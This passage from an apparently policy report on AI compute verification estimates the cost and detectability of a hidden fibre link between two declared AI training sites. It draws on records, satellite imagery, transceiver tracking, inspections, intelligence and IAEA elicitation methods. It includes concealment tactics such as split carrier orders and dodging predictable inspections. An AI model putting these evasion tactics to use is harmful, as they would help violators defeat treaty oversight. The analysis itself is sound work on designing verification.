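| Dark fibre | 120 km × $25–250 × 12 months = 0.04–0.36 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.2–1.3 | 0.7–2.8 | 2–9 | 10–30 |
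| Extra capacity on a declared link | 4–8 transceivers × $5,000–20,000 = 0.02–0.16 | 0.04 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.6–2.2 | 1–6 | 2–10 |
| Leased wavelengths | 4 × $3,105–20,800 × 12 months = 0.15–1.0 | 0.04–0.6 | 0.2–1.6 | 0.6–2.5 | 1–6 | 10–40 |

With secrecy included, the trench costs about $8 million to $25 million, and the leased wavelengths cost about $0.8 million to $4 million. Secrecy nearly doubles the price of the trench. It probably costs more than the leased wavelengths themselves, because the salaries are the same however small the link is.

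Spending more on secrecy also may not always lower a violator's chance of causing an alarm. Vetted crews from another region may attract more attention than a local contractor, and a cover company with no other business looks odd to anyone who examines it.

### Compared with the sites, and with the cost of waiting

In the example, sites A and B together hold an estimated 24,000 chips. Each site processes 30 million tokens, half of a 60-million-token batch, in every 10-second step. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so with a trillion parameters each site performs 1.8 × 10^20 operations per step. Epoch AI assumes that a rack of 72 chips can perform 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second at its peak and achieves 30 per cent of this in training. Each site therefore needs 167 racks.

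At Epoch AI's price of $3 million per rack, the racks cost $1 billion. They draw about 65 megawatts including cooling, so at about $9 million per megawatt, the buildings cost $0.6 billion. A and B together cost about $1.6 billion. Even at the highest figure, the trench and all the measures to keep it secret would cost 1.6 per cent of that, and the leased wavelengths less than 0.3 per cent.

These percentages assume that the model uses all of its parameters for every token, which many large models don't do. If A and B trained a model that used one parameter in eighteen, as Epoch AI's hypothetical model does, the same steps would need only an eighteenth of the chips, and the sites would cost about $90 million. The gradient would still have a trillion values, so the link would still need 1.6 Tbit/s. The trench would cost 9 to 28 per cent as much as the sites, which might well deter a violator,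 while leased wavelengths would cost 1 to 5 per cent.

For the larger sites, time is more expensive than fibre. If we assume for illustration that the racks lose their value evenly over four years, they cost $21 million per month whether or not anyone uses them. Ten days of complete idleness would cost as much as digging the trench at the median price. However, A and B are both declared sites, so they could do permitted work separately while they wait. If that work is worth 10 per cent less to the violator than the joint training run, each month of delay costs $2.1 million. A trench takes 6 to 20 months, so the delay would cost $13 million to $42 million. A lease takes one to six months, which would cost $2 million to $13 million.

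A violator who plans ahead can avoid most of the delay by building the link while the sites are still under construction. The delay mainly affects someone who decides to cheat later, perhaps because a rival has pulled ahead or the first route failed.

A longer delay also gives the verifier more time to detect the violation. A trench that takes 6 to 20 months to build and then operates for a year gives the verifier 18 to 32 months, compared with 13 to 18 months for leased wavelengths. If the detection probability covers only the first twelve months after work begins, a slow trench might not have carried any data by then, whereas a lease might have carried eleven months of training traffic. The two probabilities would both be valid but would describe different stages of the violation. An analyst could avoid this problem by giving two probabilities for each method, one up to the start of training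 and one up to the end of the year of operation.

### When the cheapest route is also the quietest

Leasing is cheap because somebody else has already dug the trench and installed the amplifiers, and many customers share the cost. Because that infrastructure already exists, the violator also adds almost nothing that a person outside the carrier could see. Violators would therefore often lease whether they wanted to save money or avoid attention, so a verifier cannot count on cost to push them towards digging their own trench, which is easier to notice.

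The order itself would not look unusual either. Customers who buy a terabit or more now mostly buy it as 400 Gbit/s wavelengths, according to data from the carrier Zayo reported in Fierce Network's *Zayo*. Parker found that content providers, including the major cloud companies, use nearly 80 per cent of the international bandwidth in Europe, and that the need to connect data centres increasingly drives demand. TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026) describes AI traffic as increasingly mixed with ordinary traffic on all carrier networks. Mauldin, in *Connecting the AI Revolution*, warns against attributing the growth in bandwidth to AI alone, since demand from cloud services, video and social media is still massive and rising.

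The price difference will probably grow. Schult expects 400 Gbit/s prices on major routes to fall by an average of 16 per cent a year until 2032. If Frankfurt–London prices followed that average, the four wavelengths would cost about $44,000 a year in 2032, down from $149,000. Meanwhile, underground construction costs rose by 3 per cent in 2025, and 88 per cent of the builders surveyed expected further increases in 2026.

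Leasing involves few outsiders, but they can know a lot about the link. A carrier's order has to specify both ends of the wavelength and its capacity, so one employee with access to it knows more than the many people who might see a trench. Most of those people learn only that somebody is burying a cable, and few could say where it ends. Leasing hides the link only as long as nobody who can read the carrier's records is looking for links between AI sites.

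An agreement could require carriers to report large connections between declared sites. Leasing a wavelength from a carrier would still cost the same, but it would become one of the riskiest ways to hide the link unless the carrier also lied. A government can probably force a carrier to lie, particularly one it owns, but it would then have to let some of the carrier's staff into the secret without having selected them. The violator might instead lease dark fibre, whose owner doesn't necessarily know how much capacity the customer runs over it, or use extra capacity on a declared link. A rule that covers leased wavelengths but not dark fibre would therefore add very little to the cost of hiding the link.

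Leasing also fails if the carrier has no fibre available. Demand for long-distance dark fibre among Zayo's largest customers doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to ISE Magazine's *AI Infrastructure Expansion Drives Record Demand for Fiber Networks and Bandwidth Capacity*. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Buildout Worsening Supply Costs, Permit Worries, ISPs Say* (2026), an AT&T executive said that one large data centre uses as much fibre as her company lays in a year, and Lumen described laying new fibre beside strands that the largest cloud companies had reserved. Carriers are building new routes in response. *Zayo locks in fiber supply as AI infrastructure demand intensifies* (Tomás, 2026) reports that Zayo plans 15,000 new route miles by 2030, including more than 8,000 miles of long-distance routes in collaboration with Nvidia.

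A carrier might refuse to build a route for one customer, though. Lumen's finance chief said of new long-distance routes that "the economics stink" and that the company had walked away from several such deals, according to Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new 'monster' customer*. Zayo had planned its own new routes for more than two years. A violator who finds the existing cables full may therefore have to dig a new route, at several times the price and with far more witnesses. The construction boom would help somewhat, because one more trench near a data centre looks less unusual when carriers are digging so many.

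Remote sites are the other exception. If site B were 30 km from the nearest carrier network, the connecting trench would cost about $1.8 million at the median price, which is more than a year of leased wavelengths would cost even at the Atlantic rate. Four crews would need about 25 working days to dig it. The site would also have few neighbours whose traffic could hide its own. Such cases may be fairly rare among large AI sites, since developers increasingly choose locations with both available power and high-capacity fibre, according to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*. But a Lumen subsidiary told Broadband Breakfast that data-centre developers are asking for fibre routes into rural areas where electricity is cheaper. For each pair of declared sites, a verifier could check how far both are from existing fibre and whether carriers have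 spare capacity between them. This would show which pairs a violator could join with a lease and which would probably need a trench.

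## Estimating what each source of evidence would reveal

Digging a trench from A to B would disturb the ground for months, but it would lead to an alarm only if somebody photographed the ground and somebody then understood the photograph. The same is true of a carrier's order form or a box of transceivers. An analyst can therefore break the estimate for any source of evidence into three factors:

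alarm probability = chance that a trace exists × chance that the verifier collects it in time × chance that someone recognises it

Each factor is the chance that one step succeeds, given that the step before it did. A recognition factor of 0.75, for example, means that analysts pick out the trench in 75 per cent of the cases in which they already have a usable picture of it. This is why the three factors can be multiplied. Different sources are harder to combine because they often fail together. The breakdown also helps a verifier decide what to improve, since buying more satellite images will not help if analysts cannot tell a fibre trench from a drainage ditch.

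The table applies the formula to A and B, with the factors in the same order as above. All the numbers are illustrative. The year begins with the first physical work on the link. For the trench, the example assumes the government waives its own permits, so four crews dig for about five months and the link runs for the remaining seven. The verifier can request records from permit offices and carriers, receives reports from suppliers of long-distance transceivers, buys satellite images, and may inspect one of the two sites once a year. A friendly intelligence agency also passes on what it learns. Each result is the chance that a source raises an alarm without a tip from any other source.

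| Source | New trench | Existing conduit or dark fibre | Leased carrier capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1 × 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Imagery | 1 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 | 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05 | 0 |
| Equipment tracking | 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Inspections | 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
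| Intelligence | 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 |

The inspection figures come from a simple sampling calculation. Most of the other figures are rough judgements, which a real analyst would replace with estimates from experts and field tests.

### Records of digging, fibre and circuits

Crews normally check what is already in the ground before they dig. American law generally requires them to notify a call centre, which alerts the owners of nearby pipes and cables to mark their lines. Even a government will want to avoid cutting a gas main, so somebody almost certainly has a record of a 120 km trench. Railways, road authorities and landowners may also have records.

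No single office is likely to have records of the whole route. The verifier might have to ask dozens of local bodies, some of which keep paper records or have no duty to answer. In the example, the verifier has a two-in-three chance of getting enough records. Someone then has to plot the entries on a map and notice that they form a line from one AI site to another. Water companies, power companies and broadband builders also dig long trenches, and a cover company could make its paperwork look like theirs.

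Using existing fibre leaves fewer records. A company that rents out dark fibre keeps a contract and a record of which strands it has joined together, but a government that owns the fibre needs no contract. The example therefore puts the chance that a useful record exists at 0.8. The contract may name both ends of the fibre, but it needn't mention how much data the customer will send. Many companies also rent dark fibre for innocent reasons, such as backing up their data or having a spare route in case the main one is cut.

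A lease always leaves a record at the carrier, but the violator can split the order. It can lease wavelengths from A to an exchange building, lease others from the exchange to B through a different carrier and under a different name, and have a technician join the two with short patch cables. Neither carrier's records would name both sites. A verifier with both sets of records could still match the orders by date and capacity, or ask the exchange for its list of patch cables. Even an order that names both sites would be weak evidence of joint training, since cloud companies also connect their data centres to copy stored files and distribute users' requests.

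Permits have worked well for finding data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of large AI sites explains that American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and sometimes the address, owner and building blueprints. Coverage is patchy because local governments differ in what they publish, and countries differ even more. A buried cable has no diesel generators, so it doesn't need this kind of permit. Records of a trench are probably harder to find and much less informative.

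### Photographing a trench

Digging a new trench always leaves a trace, because crews have to break the ground along the whole route. The example assumes a 0.80 chance that a satellite captures the digging and a 0.75 chance that somebody recognises it, so the alarm probability is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

Suppose the verifier tries once a month during the five months of digging, and the weather in one month does not affect the weather in the next. To reach a capture chance of 0.80, each attempt then needs only a 28 per cent chance of producing a clear picture of freshly disturbed ground, since 1 − 0.72^5 is about 0.8. Commercial satellites can try far more often. *Smartflow* (2025), a paper on software for processing satellite images, mentions that BlackSky offers monitoring up to 15 times a day. It also describes the total supply of images as nearly impossible for human analysts to examine in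 full, so recognising the digging in an image may well be harder than capturing it.

The verifier knows where both ends of the trench must be, so it can photograph the surroundings of A and B often and the land between them only occasionally. The violator can respond by digging the last few kilometres while the sites are still under construction and surrounded by bare earth. It can also use a cable plough, which cuts a narrow slit in the soil, lays the cable and lets the slit close behind it.

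Imagery can miss a cable entirely, depending on when it was laid. Teague and colleagues point out that a seabed cable laid before monitoring began, or laid in the same way as ordinary commercial cables, would have no distinguishing signature. Much the same is true of a trench on land once grass has covered it.

The chance of detection is much lower for existing conduit or dark fibre. The violator digs only if the fibre stops short of a site, and the example assumes a one in four chance of that. A crew of three could bury 5 km of cable in about 16 working days, so a satellite might miss the work, and a short trench leading to a data centre looks like any other utility connection. The example therefore puts the overall chance of detection at 0.05. For leased capacity, the chance is zero, assuming that both sites already have carrier connections. If a carrier had to dig a new connection, the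 chance would be small but above zero.

Researchers have tested software that detects construction automatically, though not on fibre trenches. The best-documented work comes from SMART, a programme run by IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches large regions for candidate sites in images with a resolution of 10 metres, then examines those candidates at 2 metres. The system's scores improved over 18 months of development, including on regions the evaluators had kept secret from the team.

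Several features that help the software find building sites would make it miss a trench. If the working strip is 5 metres wide, it covers half a pixel in the first stage. The software also discards any candidate smaller than 7,200 square metres, so it would need to detect at least 1.4 km of the strip as one continuous shape. Most importantly, it combines a year of images from each type of satellite into one median image, so a field that is bare for three weeks and green the rest of the time would look green. The second stage might do better, but it only examines places that the first stage has picked out.

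In *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) turned construction labels from the same programme into questions and answers about 21,837 satellite images, so that a language model could learn to describe what is happening at a site and what the finished building is probably for. They have not yet reported how well the model works.

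*Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (2020) reports that an older system sorted satellite images of objects and facilities into 63 categories with an accuracy of 0.83. This is close to the 0.75 in the example, but the task was easier because the system only had to classify images it was given and had no component for searching a landscape. Current models might be considerably better at both classifying and searching.

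The 0.75 is best understood as a guess, because none of this evidence supports it directly. It is the chance that experienced analysts would recognise a trench when studying sharp images of the few kilometres around each site. If they recognised only one trench in four, the estimate for imagery would fall from 0.60 to 0.20.

### Finding data centres is easier than finding cables

Researchers know much more about finding data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten described how smaller sites are harder to detect by satellite, measuring size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, yet it fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower on a building that small stands out, because only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres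 or less have one. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers look like those of a hospital or a supermarket. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence includes an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. Of the three factors, only recognition fails for small sites. The building exists and a satellite can photograph it, but it looks like other buildings. A buried cable is even harder to recognize.

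Other methods have similar limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts is visible in a utility's records, but it could also come from a factory or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need access to the airspace and show only the outside of a building. These limits apply even when nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out with full confidence.

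Epoch AI's database shows how much of the world's AI computing capacity patient researchers can find using public sources. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the database launched with 13 American sites that held about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, a share Epoch AI gave as about 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten use the 15 per cent figure, but it is now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 per cent across 86 sites in September 2026. By 6 November the estimate was 45 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 78 per cent.

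The original 15 per cent therefore mostly reflected how many sites the researchers had studied, rather than the chance of finding any given site. The newer figure has the same weakness, because Epoch AI generally starts with the largest sites, which their owners often announce. In one case, a New York Times report mentioned Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. The researchers searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A verifier looking for a cable might get a similar tip, but fibre trenches look much alike, so the verifier would have nothing distinctive to compare.

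Even good pictures can mislead experts. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and so estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside.

Finding both sites would not reveal the link anyway. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre, and notes that they "may or may not be networked together". The verifier in the example already knows where both sites are, because A and B are declared. The 45 per cent is a useful reminder of how much large, unhidden infrastructure outsiders still haven't located, but it doesn't correspond to any figure in the table.

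### Counting chips and counting transceivers

In the example, equipment tracking relies on suppliers reporting their sales of long-distance transceivers. The verifier looks for deliveries that a site's declared connections do not explain. This works equally well whether the violator digs a trench or uses existing fibre, because both require the same transceivers. Half of the purchases go unreported, perhaps because the parts are second-hand or come from a manufacturer that the violator controls. When a purchase is reported, there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody asks why a site with no declared long-distance link has bought the parts. That chance falls to 20 per cent for leased capacity, because the carrier usually owns the transceivers and buys them for many customers.

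AI chips are much easier to track. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to track new ones from the factory because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips require. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

Ownership is concentrated too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. (They give the figures in chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's estimates in H100-equivalents.) They expect researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies hold over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power.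 Most chips are much easier to trace when a few large companies own them and discuss their spending with investors.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the chips, not who uses them or which country they are in, so the 78 per cent is not a detection rate for hidden use. Likewise, a verifier could know that a company had bought a thousand long-distance transceivers without knowing which buildings they connect.

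Transceivers are harder to track than AI chips. Many companies make them, and common standards such as 400ZR often let customers replace one brand with another. Transceivers also have many legitimate buyers, including carriers, cloud companies, banks and universities. Long-distance models often have the same plug-in shape as the short-range ones that a data centre uses by the thousand, so an inspector has to read the label or query the device to tell them apart. Both kinds are small enough to carry in a pocket. A register might work better if it started with the signal-processing chips inside long-distance transceivers, since far fewer companies design those.

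The biggest difference is quantity. A and B need 24,000 AI chips to be worth joining, but the link between them needs only four 800 Gbit/s transceivers. If the sites have two optical modules per chip (another illustrative figure), they contain 48,000 modules, and the hidden link uses one in 12,000 of them. Breakages and spares could easily make an inventory wrong by more than that.

Discrepancies in chip smuggling cases can be much larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on Bloomberg's reporting about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That gap of 50,000, more than a third of the imports, is hard to overlook, though it does not prove smuggling. In another case, a broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check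 that the equipment was properly installed. The transceivers for A and B would cost $160,000 at most, and no supplier would send staff to inspect an order that small.

Even goods as valuable as AI chips are smuggled in large quantities. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China up to the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been discovered. Epoch AI assumed a median of about 25 per cent for that share. Its main text gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent, but a note gives 10 to 60 per cent.

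Epoch AI's 25 per cent is an assumption, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it is close to the table's 0.30 only by coincidence. It refers to the share of smuggled computing power exposed over two years, whereas the table gives the chance of noticing one purchase within one year. Epoch AI set its rate fairly high because catching a repeat smuggler can expose many earlier shipments, but someone who buys four transceivers once has no earlier purchases to expose. Without the compulsory sales reports that the example assumes, 0.30 would be far too optimistic.

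### Ten fibre entries out of twenty

Inspectors can look at the link directly, but only where they are allowed to go and have time to look. Suppose site A has 20 fibre entries, meaning places where a cable comes in through the wall, and the hidden link uses one of them. The inspectors pick 10 at random and follow each cable to the equipment it serves. The chance of an alarm is

entries examined ÷ total entries × chance of recognising the hidden link

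For a trench or existing fibre, the chance of recognition is 80 per cent, which gives 10/20 × 0.80 = 0.40. For leased capacity, it is 50 per cent, which gives 10/20 × 0.50 = 0.25.

Private fibres and leased wavelengths differ in what the inspectors would find at the end of the cable. A private fibre leads to undeclared long-distance transceivers. The inspectors could also unplug the fibre and measure its length with an instrument that sends in pulses of light and times the reflections. An amplifier on the route will usually block reflections from beyond it, but even the distance to the amplifier might be tens of kilometres, much further than a normal connection to a local carrier. The operator may object, because unplugging the fibre interrupts any traffic on it. A leased wavelength leaves the building on the same type of short cable as the site's internet connection. To recognise it, the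 inspectors would have to examine the carrier's circuit details or the settings of the network switches, and the site's staff can alter the settings.

A violator who wants a backup path in case of a break has to use a second entry, which makes the link easier to find. The chance that the sample misses both entries is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24 per cent, so the inspectors would examine at least one of them 76 per cent of the time. In general, if they examine *n* of *N* entries and the link uses *k* of them, the chance of missing them all is

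(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … , with k terms in all

Examining all 20 entries would double the chance of an alarm, to 0.80 for private fibre and 0.50 for a lease. After that, the only way to raise the chance further is to get better at recognising the link.

The formula depends on two conditions that a violator will try to break. The first is that the site's staff can't predict which entries the inspectors will choose. If they learn a few days ahead which 10 the inspectors will visit, they can route the link through one of the others or unplug it for the day. The second is that the hidden entry is among the 20. If the inspectors choose from a plan supplied by the site and the fibre comes in through a twenty-first hole that isn't on the plan, the chance of examining that hole is zero, however many listed entries they visit. They would do better to walk around the whole building themselves,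 or start from the network switches and follow the cables outwards.

Innocent sites can also look suspicious. Large data centres tend to have spare cables, unlabelled fibres from earlier projects and backup circuits that nobody has used for years. A long-distance transceiver on a shelf may really be a spare, as the staff say. If inspectors raise an alarm about every oddity, recognition will rise above 80 per cent, but there will also be more false alarms. There seem to be no published trials in which inspectors searched a working data centre for a hidden fibre, so the 80 and 50 per cent are the least tested numbers in the calculation, though they would be among the easiest to test.

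### People and intercepted messages

An intelligence agency might learn of the link from someone who worked on it, from intercepted messages between network engineers, or by breaking into a carrier's computers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that American agencies develop ways to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing power and how they use it. It lists intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain, but doesn't estimate how often any of them would succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the limits of signals intelligence either. Agencies keep most of their successes secret and may never learn of their failures, so outsiders have very little evidence for estimating how often these methods work.

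The number of people involved can be used to roughly check the table. The trench involves more outsiders than the lease (50 to 200, compared with 10 to 40), but each typically knows less about the link. The example therefore uses a higher value for collection for the trench (0.6, compared with 0.25 for the lease) and a lower value for recognition (0.5, compared with 0.8).

Suppose that, within each group, every outsider has the same independent chance of causing an alarm. With 100 outsiders, a 30 per cent chance for the trench means 0.36 per cent per person per year. With 20, a 20 per cent chance for the lease means 1.1 per cent. The table therefore implies that one person at the carrier is about three times as likely to cause an alarm as one person who knows something about the trench. That seems reasonable, though colleagues who share an employer and a fear of punishment will not act independently.

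The violator's main protection is to tell people as little as possible. A technician who joins two fibres in an exchange building does not need to know who is at either end. Encryption hides the content of the traffic, but not its large volume. Much of what an agency might pick up also has innocent explanations. Engineers at two sites who discuss a "new interconnect", for example, may be planning a permitted backup system. An informant who hopes for a reward may also exaggerate or make things up.

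Teague and colleagues describe a similar problem with underwater microphones. The transformers in a seabed data centre hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but so do those in wind farms, pumping stations and offshore platforms, so the hum alone does not identify the source. An intercepted reference to a fast connection at site A would be just as ambiguous unless it also mentioned site B.

The smuggling cases may overstate how easily secrets of this type leak. Journalists have found dozens of dealers in banned chips, but those dealers were looking for customers. Epoch AI notes that this makes them partly visible, and that journalists have more trouble learning about schemes that stay entirely within one organisation. A government that links two of its own sites has nothing to sell, so its secret may be considerably safer than a smuggler's.

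## Getting numbers from experts, field tests and past cases

Most of the inputs for A and B are guesses, and there are no real cases to improve them with, because nobody has yet caught a hidden link between AI sites. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem since the early 1990s, when it emerged that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. The IAEA uses a system of declarations, inspections and analysis, called safeguards, to check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. After Iraq, it also had to look for undeclared facilities.

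Inspectors can calculate their chance of missing a diversion from a declared facility fairly well, because they know how much nuclear material should be there and how accurately they can measure it. An undeclared facility, unlike a link between two known sites, could be anywhere in the country, and it isn't clear what signs would reveal it. Specialists therefore long considered the chance of detecting such a facility impossible to quantify, according to *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, which Listner, Canty and colleagues presented at an IAEA symposium in October 2014. Listner and colleagues argue that the agency needs numbers anyway, because it has to divide its budget between declared and undeclared activities and can't justify any division with figures for only one of them.

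### Four ways to estimate the chance of a miss

Listner and colleagues propose four methods for estimating the non-detection probability, which is one minus the alarm probability. The simplest is to reuse the figure for declared facilities. If inspectors using every available measure miss 10 per cent of violations there, the analyst assumes that they also miss 10 per cent at undeclared facilities. If inspectors use only half the measures, the analyst halves the detection probability from 90 to 45 per cent. Listner and colleagues concede that these figures can hardly be validated. The halving is also doubtful, because if two halves of a system worked independently and together caught 90 per cent of violations, each half would catch 68 per cent alone.

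The second method uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a prior probability to a posterior one in light of evidence. The IAEA has a catalogue of the signs that each nuclear activity tends to produce. Experts estimate how likely each sign is with and without the activity, and the analyst sets the posterior threshold above which the agency raises an alarm. A simulation runs through the possible combinations of signs, finds those that leave the posterior below the threshold, and adds up their probabilities given that the activity is taking place.

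The paper leaves open where the prior should come from. Treating all countries equally would require giving each the same prior, which the paper concedes is hardly realistic. The prior affects the detection probability as well as the posterior. If the verifier raises an alarm whenever a link is more likely than not, a country with a prior of 2 per cent triggers one only when the evidence has a likelihood ratio above 49. For a second country with a prior of 20 per cent, a ratio above 4 is enough. Evidence with a ratio of 16 would raise an alarm for the second country but not the first, so the verifier would miss more links in the country it trusted more.

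A third possibility is to count past cases:

estimated miss rate = undetected violations ÷ (undetected violations + detected violations)

The false alarm probability is likewise the number of false alarms divided by the number of compliant cases. Listner and colleagues like this method's simplicity but point out that few violations are known. A worse problem is that nobody can count the violations that are still undetected.

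The fourth method follows information through the five stages of intelligence work: planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. A violation goes unnoticed if any stage fails. If each stage has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of a miss is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. The paper applies the same formula to false alarms, so a 2 per cent error at each stage gives a false alarm probability of almost 10 per cent. This use is harder to defend because it assumes that a good analyst can never throw out a bad lead from an earlier stage.

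This last method is close to the three-factor approach behind the estimates for A and B. Like that approach, it still needs someone to supply a number for each stage, and for now that is usually an expert.

### The American elicitations

Between September 2000 and April 2002, American specialists tried expert elicitation, a systematic way of questioning experts. *Expert Elicitation and the Problem of Detecting Undeclared Activities* (Pilat, Budlong Sylvester and Stanbro, 2002) describes three rounds covering 16 steps a country might secretly take towards a nuclear weapon. Experts were asked how well the IAEA could detect each step by analysing information, including open sources.

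The organisers at Los Alamos National Laboratory sent each expert a questionnaire, background papers and a list of assumptions. The experts had to consider whether a sign of the activity would appear in the IAEA's data despite attempts at concealment, whether the agency would recognise it and follow it up, and how long the sign would last. They also had to say whether different measures would work independently. They answered in writing, received a draft showing where they disagreed, and explained their reasoning further. At the end of each round, they met in Washington to settle the remaining disputes.

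The experts agreed on nearly all the values, and Pilat and colleagues judged the exercise a success. But the paper does not publish the values, and agreement among experts is rather weak evidence that they were right. Pilat and colleagues describe the values as initial estimates that the IAEA could test against experience and adjust.

The experts also objected to parts of the exercise. The organisers had told them to assume that the IAEA would collect information as well as anyone could and that its follow-up would always work. The experts doubted the second assumption. They also worried that one news story repeated by many outlets would look like many sources. A tip from another government might decide a case, but the IAEA couldn't count on getting one.

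In their most useful objection for a link, the experts doubted that the chance of detection keeps building up for as long as the activity continues. An activity that has escaped notice for a while will probably go on escaping it unless something changes. Suppose that half of all hidden links are careless, with a 10 per cent chance of discovery each month, and half are careful, with a 1 per cent chance. The average chance is 5.5 per cent in the first month. After a year, most of the careless links have been found, and the average monthly chance for those still hidden is 3.2 per cent. After two years it is 1.8 per cent. Extrapolating from the first few months would therefore greatly overestimate the chance of detection in the second year.

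In the third round, the experts compared three hypothetical countries and found only modest differences between them. The most important factor was how much a country could make for itself, since imports create opportunities for detection. Politics seemed to matter less, and the experts thought democracies were quite capable of keeping programmes secret. For A and B, this suggests asking first whether the violator makes its own transceivers and controls its own carriers.

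### Measuring effort instead

The IAEA seems to be moving towards targets that don't require the missing probability. Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, infers from the agency's presentations that it would specify how often to do particular analyses at headquarters and, where possible, field visits. She uses fictional countries to show how an analyst might choose the frequency and depth of this work. *Standardizing Acquisition Path Analysis*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, scores how susceptible a hidden facility is to detection without giving an explicit probability. It notes that the IAEA has only limited control over how well its search for such facilities works.

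An effort target is easy to check and gives inspectors something definite to do. But given the illustrative 0.40 chance of an alarm, the verifier of A and B could meet a target of one inspection a year and still miss 60 per cent of private fibre links.

Older IAEA goals for declared material do include probabilities and deadlines. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that an advisory group proposed numerical goals in 1977 for the amount of material, detection time, detection probability and false alarm probability. The group called them provisional guidelines, and the agency accepted them as such. The time goals are one month for material that can go more or less directly into a weapon, three months if that material is in irradiated fuel, and one year for material that needs more processing, such as low-enriched uranium. Inspections are less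 frequent than these goals imply because of limited resources and resistance from member states.

Cochran's main complaint is that the shortest goal, one month, is too long. The IAEA itself estimates that a prepared country could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, so inspectors could meet the goal and still arrive after the bomb was finished. The same complaint applies to a twelve-month window for A and B, because a 100-day training run could end long before the alarm.

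### Asking experts about the 120 km link

An elicitation for A and B should start with a question that two experts can't read in different ways. For records of leased capacity, it might be:

> Imagine 100 pairs of declared AI sites like A and B, 120 km apart. In each pair, the owner secretly leases 1.6 Tbit/s each way from carriers and hides the orders as described on the attached page. The verifier may request the carriers' records under the attached rules. In how many of the 100 pairs would these records alone lead to an alarm within twelve months of the first physical work on the link?

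In a second question, experts estimate how many alarms the same records would cause in a year among 100 pairs of sites with no hidden link, and the attached rules have to define an alarm. Without this question and definition, an expert could give a high detection figure by imagining a very suspicious verifier.

Each expert should also estimate the existence, collection and recognition factors separately, because few people know about all three. For example, a carrier's order manager can judge what the records contain but may not know how a foreign agency would read them, and should be free to leave that estimate blank.

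The experts answer alone, in writing. For each number they give a best estimate, plus a low and a high value that they expect the truth to fall outside one time in ten. The organisers then circulate the experts' reasons without names, and everyone may revise their answers. The American rounds ended with a meeting to reach consensus, but here it would be better to keep the disagreements, because a senior person can persuade the others to accept a narrow range that nobody's evidence supports.

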